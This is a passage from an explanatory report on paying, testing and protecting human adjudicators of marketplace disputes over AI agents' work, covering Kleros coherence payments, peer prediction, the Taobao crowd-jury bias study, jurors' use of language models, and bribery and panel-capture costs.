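Coherence payments reward a juror for predicting the final ruling, even if that ruling is wrong. Suppose a juror in the coffee case reads the parties' messages and finds that the buyer had approved a sample list with three cafés on it. The juror thinks the seller should win, but also thinks each of the other two jurors has an 80% chance of missing the message and voting for the buyer. With a 200 USDC penalty and no appeal, voting for the seller leaves this juror 123 USDC worse off on average than voting for the buyer.

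Accord reduces this risk by paying every juror according to the final ruling, after any appeals. A lone dissenter who turns out to be right takes all 15 USDC in fees and 400 USDC from the other two jurors. A juror who joins the other two gets 5 USDC whatever happens later, because Accord returns the money to the panel if none of its jurors matched the final ruling. A juror who is sure of being alone should dissent if a later panel has a better than one in three chance of agreeing. In a $60 dispute, that chance is close to zero because hardly anyone would pay for an appeal.

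Beccuti and Schneider prove that no payment rule in their model can fully solve this problem. Suppose one answer is more likely from the start, and the other voters will choose it whatever their evidence suggests. The honest vote of someone who has studied the matter depends on what the evidence shows, but everyone else votes the same way regardless. The payer therefore has no way to tell which vote is honest, and can't make the honest vote pay strictly more in both cases.

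Kleros has met a milder form of the problem. Kleros' *Uncommon answers*, an undated article on its blog, describes its Humanity Court, where "Reject from List" wins about 85% of the time. A juror who always votes to reject is therefore right 85% of the time without reading anything. If the common answer wins a share *t* of cases and the fee is *F*, this strategy loses money only when the penalty *D* satisfies

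*D* > *Ft*/(1 − *t*).

At 85%, the penalty must be about 5.7 times the fee. At 95%, it must be 19 times the fee, so a careful juror who makes one mistake loses the pay from 19 cases. Kleros recognises that some honest jurors may not accept such a risk, even if they would come out ahead on average.

### Smaller penalties for harder cases

As one remedy, Kleros considers paying jurors less for the common answer and more for the rare one. In its example, the common answer wins 95% of the time and careful jurors are right 99% of the time. If the work on each case is worth $5 and jurors get $2.50 for a correct common answer, the penalty for wrongly choosing that answer can fall by about half, but jurors must get about $54 for a correct rare answer. Charging the parties $54 a juror in every case would be too expensive, so Kleros suggests charging the average of about $5.10 and saving the surplus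 from common outcomes to pay for rare ones.

Its other proposal varies the penalty with the difficulty of the case. Each juror votes and also predicts what share of the votes each answer will get. A juror on the losing side then forfeits

*D* × (1 − the average share that the other jurors predicted for the losing answer).

If the other jurors expected an answer to get 1% of the votes, a juror who chose it loses 99% of the full penalty; if they expected 40%, the juror loses 60%. An honest juror should make most of their mistakes in close cases, while a juror who always votes the same way will also be wrong in obvious ones.

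Kleros tests this on an invented court where 90% of cases are clear. Honest jurors match the outcome in 99% of the clear cases and 60% of the others. The common answer wins 89% of the clear cases and half of the rest. With $5 of work per case, these are the smallest fees and penalties that make honest work break even and always voting for the common answer unprofitable:

| | Fixed penalty | Penalty that varies with difficulty |
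|---|---|---|
| Fee for a correct vote | $7.50 | $6.85 |
| Full penalty | $43 | $45 |
| Honest juror's usual loss when wrong | $43 | $27 |

The full penalty is slightly higher under the new rule, but honest jurors rarely pay all of it. The rule would make the work less risky for them, though not much cheaper for the marketplace.

The calculation leaves out the extra payments needed to get jurors to predict accurately. Without these payments, jurors could protect one another by always predicting an even split, which would halve every penalty. Kleros also raises the possibility of requiring written reasons and letting others challenge jurors who don't provide them. That would make it harder for a person to vote without looking at the case, although a language model could write plausible reasons in seconds.

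### Scoring reports against other reports

Kleros took the idea of asking jurors for predictions from peer prediction. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes this as a way to get truthful reports by comparing them with one another when the truth is unavailable or too costly to observe. In the original 2005 version, summarised in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a person's reward depends on how well their report predicts that of a randomly chosen peer. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is.

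The difference from a coherence payment is clearest in a court where one side usually wins. Suppose the buyer deserves to win 90% of cases and a juror who reads the evidence reaches the right view 80% of the time. Honest jurors will report "seller" in 26% of cases. A juror who thinks the seller should win should expect another juror to agree only 38% of the time, so a plain reward for agreement encourages that juror to report "buyer".

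Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe several alternatives, including one that pays more for agreement on a rare answer. It divides the reward by how often people give that answer. With a basic reward of $10 for matching one other juror, the average payments are:

| Juror's honest view | Plain reward, reports "buyer" | Plain reward, reports "seller" | Scaled reward, reports "buyer" | Scaled reward, reports "seller" |
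|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer should win | $7.84 | $2.16 | $10.59 | $8.32 |
| Seller should win | $6.15 | $3.85 | $8.32 | $14.79 |

Under the scaled rule, honest reporting pays more in both rows. An honest juror averages $11.68 a case, while one who always reports "buyer" averages $10. Reading the evidence therefore earns only $1.68 more, and the marketplace would have to triple all the scaled payments to cover $5 of work.

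Peer prediction has the same basic weakness as coherence payments, because jurors can coordinate on something other than the truth. Gao and colleagues studied students who grade one another's essays. A student can judge an essay's length or spelling at a glance, and other students will notice the same features. They prove that when people share such easily observed information, no scheme that relies only on their reports and requires no knowledge of how their information is distributed can guarantee that careful honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. In the coffee case, jurors could coordinate by just counting the account names that contain the word "café".

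Gao and colleagues found mixed results in earlier experiments. People reported truthfully in three studies, but in another they colluded on uninformative reports.

The theory also makes assumptions that don't suit juries. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees require people to value each extra point of their score equally. A juror who fears losing $200 more than they would enjoy winning it doesn't meet this requirement. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves an approximate guarantee for people who start with different beliefs, but the guarantee needs many participants, and a typical first panel has three.

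Someone who controls two jurors can also exploit the scoring. In an example from Kleros, honest jurors would expect about a third of the votes to go to the less popular answer. The cheater votes for that answer twice while predicting that only 10% of jurors will choose it. If the program happens to compare those two votes with each other, the agreement looks surprising and earns a score of 10 instead of about 3.

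### When jurors copy a language model

Language models give jurors a new way to agree with very little effort. If two jurors paste the evidence into the same model and submit its answer, their votes will usually match. Kleros is unsure whether to treat a juror's use of AI as cheating, since a good model might rule more reliably than some people. But if a marketplace escalates a case because its AI judge was uncertain, it gains little from paying people to ask a similar model.

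Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect workers who copy a language model's answers. The organiser asks a model the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the organiser scores workers by how much more often two workers' answers match on the same question than on different questions. Workers who think for themselves should agree in ways that the model's answer doesn't explain. A worker who copies the model should score close to zero.

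The researchers tested their method on real ratings of offensive comments and of AI-written answers, replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen real worker would score higher than a randomly chosen cheat, which would be 50% if the scores were random. For the ratings of AI-written answers, this probability was 85% with their method, 70% with ordinary peer prediction and 65% with simple agreement. For offensive comments, it was already 89% with ordinary peer prediction, and their method raised it only to 91%.

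The method works best if the organiser uses the same model as the cheats. It also can't reliably catch people who form their own opinion and blend it with the model's answer. Workers in these datasets answered an average of 73 to 180 questions, depending on the dataset. Most jurors hear far fewer cases, so a marketplace would have much less data on each person. The tests used older models such as GPT-4, and a better model might agree with careful jurors so often that little independent human judgment would remain to measure.

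### Paying for agreement with a trusted answer

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler approach. A trusted evaluator examines a random sample of cases, and jurors' pay in those cases depends on whether they agreed with the evaluator. In all other cases, jurors receive a fixed payment. Because no juror's pay depends on what the others do, each has a reason to read the evidence even if everyone else is guessing. The researchers prove that this approach needs fewer trusted evaluations than combining the same checks with any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined. They had used such a system for three years in a large university class and found that it worked well.

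The bonuses must be large if checks are rare. In the earlier example, a juror reached 75% accuracy only if a true vote raised their expected pay by $20. If a reliable expert checks one vote in ten, the bonus for agreeing with the expert must be $200. The marketplace would then pay an average of $15 per vote in bonuses, plus the cost of the expert's time.

A marketplace might need fewer experts if they checked only some adjudicators, whose work then served as the standard for the others. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) shows how to do this when people have different but related tasks. The manager starts with the person whose work is closest to the manager's own expertise, and bases that person's pay on what the manager can check. That person now has a reason to work whatever the others do, so their report can help determine the next person's pay,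 and so on down the chain. Unlike mutual checking, this leaves no equilibrium in which everyone shirks because they expect the others to.

The chain also costs more, because the manager must ignore useful information from people lower in the chain when paying those above them. Each link works only if the two tasks it connects are closely related. For example, a marketplace can easily check an adjudicator's rulings on missing rows, but those rulings would help little in judging a colleague's decision about whether a café counts as a roaster.

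## How well do paid and volunteer adjudicators judge?

Nobody has published a study of how well human adjudicators decide disputes over AI agents' work. The largest study of online jurors covers shopping disputes decided by unpaid jurors.

In 2012 the Chinese company Alibaba opened a public jury for its shopping site Taobao. By the end of 2018, more than 1.7 million volunteers had voted on 16 million cases, including some about issues such as abusive language in reviews. *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang, covers purchase disputes from June 2016 to February 2018. Its data section lists 618,329 cases, on which 155,520 jurors cast 6.2 million votes, though its introduction gives the number of cases as more than 630,000.

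In a typical case, a buyer complains that the goods don't match the description and the seller refuses a refund. The buyer can then take the case to Taobao's customer service or to the jury. Jurors must have had an account for over a year, have a good credit history and pass an exam. They read both sides' evidence separately and vote anonymously. For most of the period, the first side to get seven votes won, though the winner needed 16 at the beginning and end.

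Taobao jurors earn ten points towards a higher rank for each purchase dispute they vote on, whichever way they vote. They therefore have no reason to guess what the other jurors think, unlike jurors who are paid for voting with the majority.

The jury took a median of 73 minutes to decide a case after it was submitted, while customer service usually took three or four days. A quarter of the jury's cases took almost 19 hours or more. The median was 40 minutes when seven votes were enough and 22 hours when a side needed 16. The data doesn't record when jurors opened a case, so it can't show how long they spent reading.

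### Measuring bias without knowing the right answer

Sellers complained that the jury was unfair because about 80% of jurors were buyers. Counting wins would not test this, since buyers might win more often because they have better cases. The researchers instead used Taobao's random assignment of cases. Taobao groups cases at random into packs, sends each pack to randomly selected jurors and shuffles the order for each juror, so buyers and sellers on the jury see much the same mix of disputes.

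They then compared votes within each case. If a buyer and a seller serving as jurors read the same evidence and vote differently, the difference has to come from the jurors. Over millions of votes, a consistent gap between buyers and sellers shows bias even if nobody knows who deserved to win.

One possible flaw is that jurors can skip cases, and Taobao keeps no data on skipping. Its managers said that skipping was rare and that doing it repeatedly could get an account suspended. The researchers also found no sign that sellers were picking out easy wins for their own side. If they were, sellers should have cast a larger share of the sixth and seventh votes when the first five had all gone to the seller. They cast 15.0% of the later votes in those cases and 16.3% when the first five had all gone to the buyer.

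On Taobao, seller jurors were 4.07 percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to vote for the seller in the same case. About 40% of all votes went to sellers, so this gap is a relative difference of roughly 10%. When the first three votes had split 2–1, the gap among the next four voters was about a third larger than in other cases. A marketplace that sends only its unclear disputes to people should therefore expect more bias than Taobao's average.

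This could matter when a marketplace recruits adjudicators, because the people best able to judge whether an agent's code works are often those who build and sell agents. Judging by the evidence from Taobao, they would tend to favour the seller.

### How much experience it takes

The gap was about 23 points among jurors with no experience and 1.3 points at the median level of experience, a fall of 95%. That median is calculated across votes rather than jurors, and the top 1% of jurors cast over 70% of the votes. The median vote came from someone who had judged more than 10,000 cases, while the median juror decided three in the whole period.

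Kwan and colleagues' formula gives the gap at other levels of experience:

| Experience points | Equivalent in purchase disputes | Gap between seller and buyer jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 23 points |
| 141 (the median juror) | 14 | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 6 points |
| 133,547 (the median vote) | 13,355 | 1.3 points |

Biased jurors may have left sooner, which would make the experienced ones look less biased. The researchers also followed the same jurors over time and found that their bias fell as they judged more cases. This result is less certain, because it was not statistically significant in the seven-vote period unless the researchers left out people who had voted on only a few days.

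Few agent marketplaces could give jurors that much practice. In the invented marketplace described earlier, people hear 100 disputes. Even if the same three jurors heard them all, each would hear only 100 cases, and Taobao's jurors still had a gap of about 10 points after that many.

Telling jurors how their cases ended seems to have made them more biased. Suppose a buyer on the jury sided with the seller in four of ten cases, then learns that the majority did so in six. The researchers estimate that a difference of this size widens the gap between buyer and seller jurors by about six points in later votes. Coherence payments may have the same effect, since a juror who loses part of a stake learns that the majority disagreed.

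### Why larger panels helped little

A biased vote changes the result only if the case is close. To find out how often that happened, the researchers simulated 500 days of the jury, with 1,000 cases a day and jurors who joined, left and gained experience as the real ones did. They could measure the gap between buyers and sellers but could not tell which group was biased, so they calculated the effect both ways. Bias changed 2.17% of outcomes if it lay entirely with buyers and 0.31% if it lay entirely with sellers. The higher figure rose to 3.1% when they simulated a larger share of close cases.

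They also tried other ways of running the jury:

| Rule | Outcomes changed if buyers are biased | Outcomes changed if sellers are biased |
|---|---|---|
| First side to seven votes | 2.17% | 0.31% |
| First side to 16 votes | 1.79% | 0.30% |
| Twice as many new jurors | 2.54% | 0.36% |
| New jurors vote first | 3.35% | 0.34% |
| Experienced jurors finish the close cases | 1.28% | 0.09% |
| The same, with new jurors finishing the clear cases | 1.31% | 0.11% |

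Requiring 16 votes more than doubled the work but reduced the effect of bias by only 4% to 17%. Experienced jurors tend to vote first, so the extra votes came from people with less practice and more bias. Recruiting more jurors made things worse because new jurors are very active on their first day, take places from experienced ones and then mostly leave.

At the invented marketplace's fee of $15 per vote, the larger panel would cost about $160 more per case. It would prevent at most four biased outcomes in 1,000 cases, at a cost of about $42,000 each. That is an expensive way to deal with bias, although a larger panel also reduces random mistakes, which this figure leaves out.

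Sending close cases to experienced jurors worked much better, cutting the effect of bias by 41% to 71% without adding votes. Anyone could cast the first five votes, but if these split 3–2, as they did in about 18% of cases, only jurors with at least 54,600 points could cast the rest. An agent marketplace could copy this rule once it had enough experienced jurors.

### What the Taobao study leaves out

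The study measures only one kind of bias, the gap between how buyers and sellers on the jury vote, because nobody knows which side should have won each case. If both groups misread the same sort of evidence in the same way, the gap would be zero but the rulings would still be wrong. Appeals can't reveal these errors either, since fewer than 100 cases in the data are marked as appealed. The researchers suggest comparing the jury's decisions with those of experts such as customer service staff.

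Kwan and colleagues found that jurors on Taobao voted with the majority of the other jurors 76% of the time. Going from no experience to the median level made a juror about eight percentage points more likely to do so. They take the increase as a sign of better judgement, since Taobao doesn't reward agreement, but acknowledge that experienced jurors may just have become better at guessing the result.

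Agreement could equal accuracy only if the majority were always right. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the majority is right and *g* the share in which a juror votes with it. If there are two possible answers and the juror agrees equally often with right and wrong majorities, the juror's accuracy is

*gm* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *m*).

With *g* at 76%, a juror is right 71% of the time if the majority is right in 90% of cases, and 55% of the time if the majority is right in 60%. Taobao's figures are consistent with either rate of majority accuracy.

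### What more money buys

Taobao's jurors are volunteers, so their decisions can't show whether paying jurors would make them more accurate. In studies of other tasks, the effect of pay depended on whether researchers raised the fee or tied it to the quality of the answers.

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) asked 611 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to put traffic-camera photographs in the order they were taken. Workers got nothing extra, one cent, five cents or ten cents for each set. Those who earned more sorted more sets but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the higher fee did not make them feel better paid or try harder.

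This fits Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's model, in which a fee that doesn't depend on the vote gives jurors no reason to put in effort. A marketplace that doubled its fixed fee might find jurors more easily and resolve cases sooner, but it shouldn't expect better rulings from the same people.

Pay that depends on quality can improve work. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) offered Mechanical Turk workers bonuses for good work. The bonuses improved quality on some tasks, such as proofreading, if they were large enough for workers to care about. They didn't help on tasks where extra effort made little difference to the result.

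Paying for agreement also has some support. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen divided 2,159 workers among 14 incentive schemes, some financial and some social, asked them questions about a website's content, and checked their responses against known correct answers. Workers were most accurate when they had to think about how others would answer and their pay depended on it. Most of the other schemes had weak effects. The result is encouraging for coherence payments, but a careful reader could find the answers on the page.

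Even very large rewards may not correct a mistaken way of thinking. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong, such as probability estimates in which they ignore how common something is. Some students earned nothing for a correct answer, some earned a normal laboratory payment and some could earn more than a month's income. The students with the most at stake spent about 40% longer on the problems but did only slightly better or no better.

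None of these experiments involved a dispute between two parties. For the coffee case, they suggest that an accuracy bonus might get an adjudicator to read far enough to find that the buyer had approved a sample list that included cafés. The bonus would help less if the adjudicator had read everything but misunderstood what the buyer meant by "roaster".

### Kleros's record

Kleros, which pays its jurors, has decided far fewer disputes than Taobao's jury. *Decentralized justice*, a review written partly by members of Kleros, counted more than 1,500 disputes by October 2023, five years after the launch. Taobao's jury took about a day and a half to decide as many purchase disputes. Kleros had still handled far more disputes than its competitors. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman reported in 2023 that Aragon Court, which worked in much the same way, had decided fewer than 50.

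More recent figures come from Kleros itself, in its update on 2025:

| Type of case | Number decided |
|---|---|
| Whether an entry belongs on a list (Curation Court) | 508, of which 235 in 2025 |
| Customers against the crypto exchange Lemon | Nearly 120 |
| Consumer complaints in the Argentine city of Junín | Nearly 15 |
| Official cases in Lavalle, in Argentina's Mendoza province | 3 |

The list disputes are the most common, and they resemble a check against acceptance criteria more than an argument about what a buyer wanted. The Lemon cases are closer to a dispute over a service. Kleros reports "high levels of customer satisfaction" with the Lemon cases, but gives no survey results or measure of whether the rulings were right.

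In an early pilot, Doges on Trial, people submitted pictures to a list of "doges", an internet joke about a breed of dog, and jurors decided whether disputed pictures belonged there. The jurors used only 49 blockchain addresses, and one person can have several. According to Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3*, most cases were unanimous. Jurors would be expected to agree on whether an animal is a dog, so this is little evidence of how they would handle a disputed brief.

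The pilot offers a very small test of accuracy, because some of the submitted pictures were of cats. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* gives the votes for one such case. In the first two rounds of that case, before anyone had set up a contract to bribe the jurors, eight of nine votes correctly rejected the picture.

High network fees appear to have kept many Kleros jurors from voting in the second round of six cases that ran at the same time. Under the standard Kleros rule, as Schuh describes it, each appeal doubles the panel and adds one juror, so a first panel of three is followed by a second of seven. The six second rounds should therefore have produced 42 votes, but Kleros lists only 23. In one case only two jurors voted, and they disagreed.

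### What critics say about Kleros

In 2020 Schwartzbach noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors converge on the truth was conjecture. The later figures are counts of cases and votes, so they don't show how often the rulings match a trusted answer.

Agreement among jurors is weaker evidence of good judgment on Kleros than on Taobao, because Kleros pays jurors to agree. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) published a stronger objection, that predicting what a crowd will decide is different from judging, even when the prediction is correct.

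The objection fairly describes what Kleros rewards. Whether it matters to the parties depends on how often the two activities lead to different rulings. That should rarely happen over a picture of a cat, but it could easily happen in the coffee case, as it did for the juror who found the approved sample list.

Other critics worry about who the jurors are. In *Kleros*, written for the Cyberjustice Laboratory at the University of Montreal, Jinzhe Tan points out that the service does little to vet them. *Decentralized justice* (2023) confirms that jurors need not prove their identity or expertise, and it lists lazy voting among the problems that still need research. Taobao, by comparison, requires its unpaid adjudicators to pass an exam and have an account at least a year old.

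Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, add that some jurors serve mainly to earn a return on their tokens. People who can afford large stakes are also more likely to be selected, and the pool leans towards those who already know cryptocurrency well. The article bases these claims on earlier legal writing, not on voting data. The lean towards people who know cryptocurrency might be less of a problem in a dispute over software than in one over a tenancy, but Taobao's results suggest that jurors who resemble one side may favour it.

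### When the human asks a model

A marketplace that pays human adjudicators for a judgement its AI judge couldn't provide may not get one, because the adjudicators may use AI themselves. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on records of their keystrokes and a program trained to recognise AI-written text.

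The sample was small, and writing a summary is a different task from deciding a dispute. Adjudicators might use models less, because a vote takes no writing, or more, because the evidence takes longer to read. Models have also improved much since 2023, which makes it more tempting to hand them the work.

If adjudicators did use models at those rates, the models' answers would decide many panel cases. Suppose each of three jurors independently has a 33% chance of submitting an answer from the same model. At least two would do so in about 26% of cases, and the model's answer would decide those cases whatever the third juror thought. At 46%, this would happen in 44% of cases.

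In those cases, the marketplace pays $45 for an answer it could have got from software, while the parties believe three people considered their dispute.

A marketplace that judged its human panels by their rate of agreement would even see an improvement as fewer people read the evidence.

Simple measures reduce crowd workers' use of language models. In a later experiment, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a model when they had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. If each of three jurors had a 15% chance of using the same model, at least two would submit its answer in about 6% of cases. The researchers also found that summaries written with a model were of high quality but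 resembled one another, so a marketplace that checked only the quality of its adjudicators' written reasons would probably not notice that they had used one.

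## How can adjudicators be bribed or captured?

Adjudicators who read every page can still rule dishonestly. Suppose the coffee dispute has reached a panel of three jurors. Several things could corrupt the ruling:

- The seller pays two of the jurors to vote for it.
- The jurors agree in a private chat that they will all vote for the buyer, and collect their coherence payments without opening the file.
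- One person holds two of the three seats under different names.
- The marketplace picks the jurors, earns its fees from sellers, and stops picking jurors who rule against its best customers.

A defence against one form of bribery or capture may not work against another. For example, hiding the jurors' names makes it harder for the seller to find them, but the marketplace still knows who they are.

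### What an adjudicator stands to lose

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying law enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would have something to lose if anyone caught them taking a bribe. Let *b* be the bribe, *p* the chance of being caught and *L* the income that a caught adjudicator loses. An adjudicator who cares only about money refuses the bribe when

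*b* < *pL*.

If the bribe is $100 and the chance of being caught is 3%, the adjudicator must have more than $3,333 to lose for the expected loss to exceed the bribe. At $10 a case, that is the pay from about 333 future cases.

Jurors on casual panels rarely have much to lose by being dismissed. The invented marketplace pays each juror $15 for half an hour, so a juror who could earn $30 an hour elsewhere would lose nothing. Even a juror with no other work, who expected to hear all 100 of the marketplace's human cases, would lose only $1,500. With a 3% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $45, which deters only bribes below that amount.

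Small disputes at least attract small bribes. A seller with $60 at stake won't spend more than $60, or $30 for each of two jurors, and the risk of losing $1,000 in future income would deter a juror from accepting that. In a $2,000 dispute, the seller could offer each juror almost $1,000, and each would need to have about $33,000 in future income at risk to be deterred. A seller who expects many disputes might pay more to keep one adjudicator friendly.

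A marketplace with low-paid jurors has more to gain from catching bribery than from raising pay. For example, if random audits raised the chance of detection from 3% to 30%, the income needed to deter a $100 bribe would fall from $3,333 to $333. A stake adds to what the juror can lose, but its effect also depends on detection. A $200 stake raises the largest bribe deterred by $6 when the chance of detection is 3% and by $60 when it is 30%.

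### Bribes that pay only if they fail

Coherence payments are open to a stranger kind of bribe, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, called the "p + epsilon" attack. Suppose each juror gets $15 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise, and most jurors think the buyer should win. The seller puts money into a smart contract that promises $16 to any juror who votes for the seller, but only if the buyer wins anyway. Each juror then faces these payments:

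| | The buyer wins | The seller wins |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes for the buyer | $15 | $0 |
| Juror votes for the seller | $16, from the bribe | $15 |

A juror earns more by voting for the seller, however the other jurors vote. If every juror works this out, the seller wins and the bribe contract pays nobody, so the bribe costs nothing.

The seller could make a similar offer to jurors paid a fixed fee, but jurors who expected the bribe to succeed would gain nothing by voting as the seller asked. Under a coherence payment, the marketplace would pay those jurors for the wrong vote.

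Kleros makes the attack harder by giving the stakes of losing jurors to the winners. If one juror refuses the bribe and a later panel agrees with that juror, he or she collects the stakes of everyone else on the original panel. The attacker has to promise each juror more than that amount. If each losing juror forfeits $50, the promises total at least $300 for a panel of three, $2,100 for seven and $10,500 for 15. An attacker can avoid promising this much by paying only jurors in the deciding round, but those jurors then have to guess whether anyone will appeal.

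Jurors who trust one another can also use the offer against the seller. If two vote for the buyer and one votes for the seller, the buyer wins and the three jurors have $46 to share, compared with $45 if they all vote for the seller.

### What jurors did in Doges on Trial

Attackers tried both ordinary bribes and this kind in Doges on Trial, the pilot in which jurors decided whether pictures showed a "doge". Some wrote an offer in the picture to share the payout with jurors. Jurors had no guarantee that the attackers would pay, and few took the offer.

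Others used smart contracts to guarantee payment. In six cases about pictures of cats, the contract covered votes in the first two rounds. In a seventh, it covered only the deciding round. That case reached its sixth round, the last the rules allowed, so the jurors in that round knew the offer applied to them.

| Rounds with a guaranteed bribe | Votes for the cat | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| First two rounds of the six cases | 8 | 33 |
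| Last round of the seventh case | 24 | 98 |

About a fifth of the 163 votes went to the briber's side, in favor of the cats. Kleros reports 33 such votes, though its own tallies add up to 32. The bribed side won two of the 12 early rounds and tied another. After one of those wins, a community member appealed, and 14 jurors who were not offered a bribe unanimously rejected the cat.

Kleros calculates that so few votes for the cats would be extremely unlikely if people willing to take the bribe held half of the staked tokens. The calculation assumes that votes are independent, which Kleros itself doubts. Of the ten jurors who voted more than once on these cases, eight always voted the same way. The result therefore reflects one small group more than jurors in general.

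Kleros gives several reasons why most jurors refused the bribes. The early jurors liked the project and wanted it to work. The offer was hard to understand, and the attacker's contract might have hidden a way to avoid paying. Several jurors also said the bribes were too small, which suggests that a larger one might have worked. A juror today could ask a language model to explain the offer and check the contract, so confusion probably offers less protection now.

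A cat is also an easy case to judge. If a fifth of jurors take the bribe and the rest always vote correctly, the briber wins about 10% of cases heard by three jurors. If the case is instead as unclear as the coffee dispute, and jurors who refuse the bribe are wrong 20% of the time, the bribe raises the panel's error rate from 10% to 30%.

### How much money can a panel safely decide?

Schuh caps the value of the disputes that an Accord court should hear at the cost of bribing the panels or the cost of buying a majority of the stake, whichever is lower. If a dispute is worth more than that, someone has a reason to attack the court.

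To bribe a panel, the attacker needs two of three jurors. If the loser appeals each time, the attacker also needs four of seven, then eight of 15 and 16 of 31. Schuh assumes that each bribed juror wants at least the fee *f* and the penalty *λ*. For a first panel of *J* jurors and *m* appeals, the total is

*C*<sub>bribe</sub> = ½(*J* + 1)(2<sup>*m*+1</sup> − 1)(*f* + *λ*).

For Accord's 2,000 USDC freelance job, with its 5 USDC fee and a penalty of 200 USDC, the number of appeals determines whether the dispute is under the ceiling:

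| Appeals by the loser | Jurors to bribe | Cost in USDC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 410 |
| One | 6 | 1,230 |
| Two | 14 | 2,870 |
| Three | 30 | 6,150 |

The court is therefore safe for this job only if the wronged party would appeal at least twice. Schuh concedes that nothing forces that party to appeal, and that an attacker could pay it to let the deadline pass.

Buying a majority of the stake costs about

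*C*<sub>stake</sub> = ½*Wu*,

where *W* is the number of tokens that jurors have staked and *u* is the price of one. If 100 jurors have each staked 1,000 USDC, half of the total is 50,000 USDC. Bribery is much cheaper, so it sets the ceiling.

The real ceiling may be lower than either formula suggests. Accord penalises only jurors who vote against the final ruling, so bribed jurors lose nothing if their side wins. The attacker needs to insure them against losing, which the p + epsilon contract does, and Schuh accepts that such a contract costs nothing when it works. The attacker must have 6,150 USDC available but may get it all back.

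The attacker may also recover the cost of a majority stake. Schuh expects a captured court's token to collapse while the attacker still holds it. A court's own token could collapse this way, but Accord also lets a court use USDC, which would keep its value. An attacker could deposit enough USDC to outweigh the honest jurors, win the case and withdraw the deposit.

Even a minority stake can be valuable to an attacker. Accord draws jurors in proportion to their stake, so someone with 40% of the total stake would control a majority of a three-person panel about 35% of the time. In a 2,000 USDC dispute that nobody appeals, that chance is worth about 700 USDC. The same stake also gives its owner a chance to control the panel in every other case before the court, so a court should compare the cost of an attack with the total value of its open disputes, not just the value of the largest.

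*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a stake protects a case only if the stake's owner takes part in it. In its design for betting markets, voters commit stakes to a particular dispute. The program accepts the dispute only if an attacker would have to risk at least as much as they could gain from a wrong result. It also pays voters to check the evidence. In a simulation based on Polymarket's records, 99% of the accepted markets needed rewards of no more than about $120, or $20 if checking was cheap. These rewards are small for a large market, but $120 is twice the price of the coffee list.

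### Hiding the jurors and their votes

A briber has to reach the adjudicators deciding the case and confirm that they ruled as agreed. Most technical defences are meant to prevent one or the other.

*ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) proposes that secret panels of judges decide whether to return stolen tokens to their owner. A program picks perhaps 12 judges at random from a large pool. Each judge knows they were picked but not who else was, and a judge who follows the protocol can't prove to an outsider that they are on the panel. The names become public only after everyone has voted. The paper calls bribery under this arrangement "more difficult (but not impossible)".

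A seller can bribe panel members without knowing who they are, provided their names and individual votes later become public. The seller could announce that a smart contract will pay anyone who turns out to have been on the panel and voted in the seller's favour.

Wang and colleagues also pay judges the same amount however they vote, which removes the coherence payment that a p + epsilon attack relies on. But they would allow the program to expel judges who often vote with a very small minority, which would give judges who want to keep the job some reason to vote with the majority.

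In Accord, a juror seals a vote by publishing a hash of it combined with a secret random number, then reveals the vote and the number later. Nobody can read the vote from the hash, but the juror can still prove it to a briber by privately sharing the vote and the number, which the briber can check against the published hash.

Schuh is considering a bounty for anyone who exposes a juror for disclosing their vote, funded by slashing that juror's stake. Jurors would then be reluctant to send proof of their votes to a briber, who could report them and collect the bounty. But Accord publishes every vote at the end, so a briber could wait and pay then.

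Random selection prevents a party from bribing the panel before the case begins. It also stops people from gaining an advantage with fake identities, because, as Kleros' *Long Paper* explains, the chance of selection depends on the number of tokens staked. Splitting 1,000 tokens among ten accounts doesn't help, but a rich attacker still gets more seats than a poor one. Random selection offers little protection once the draw is over. Schuh assumes that an attacker can then see the whole panel, and Accord's example takes about four days from start to finish.

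Proof of personhood deals with the rich attacker more directly. An Accord court can require each juror account to hold a credential from an approved issuer, certifying, for example, that the account's owner is a unique human or a licensed dentist. Accord allows each account only one seat on a panel. If the issuer gives each person one credential, someone who owns most of the stake can fill only one of three seats.

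The issuer then becomes the weak point, since it might hand out credentials carelessly or refuse them to honest people. An attacker could also rent credentials from people who have no interest in serving. Two jurors with valid credentials can still agree on how to vote. Kleros concedes that it often can't prevent jurors from communicating, and relies partly on the threat of an appeal to jurors outside the deal.

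### The disputed mineral deal

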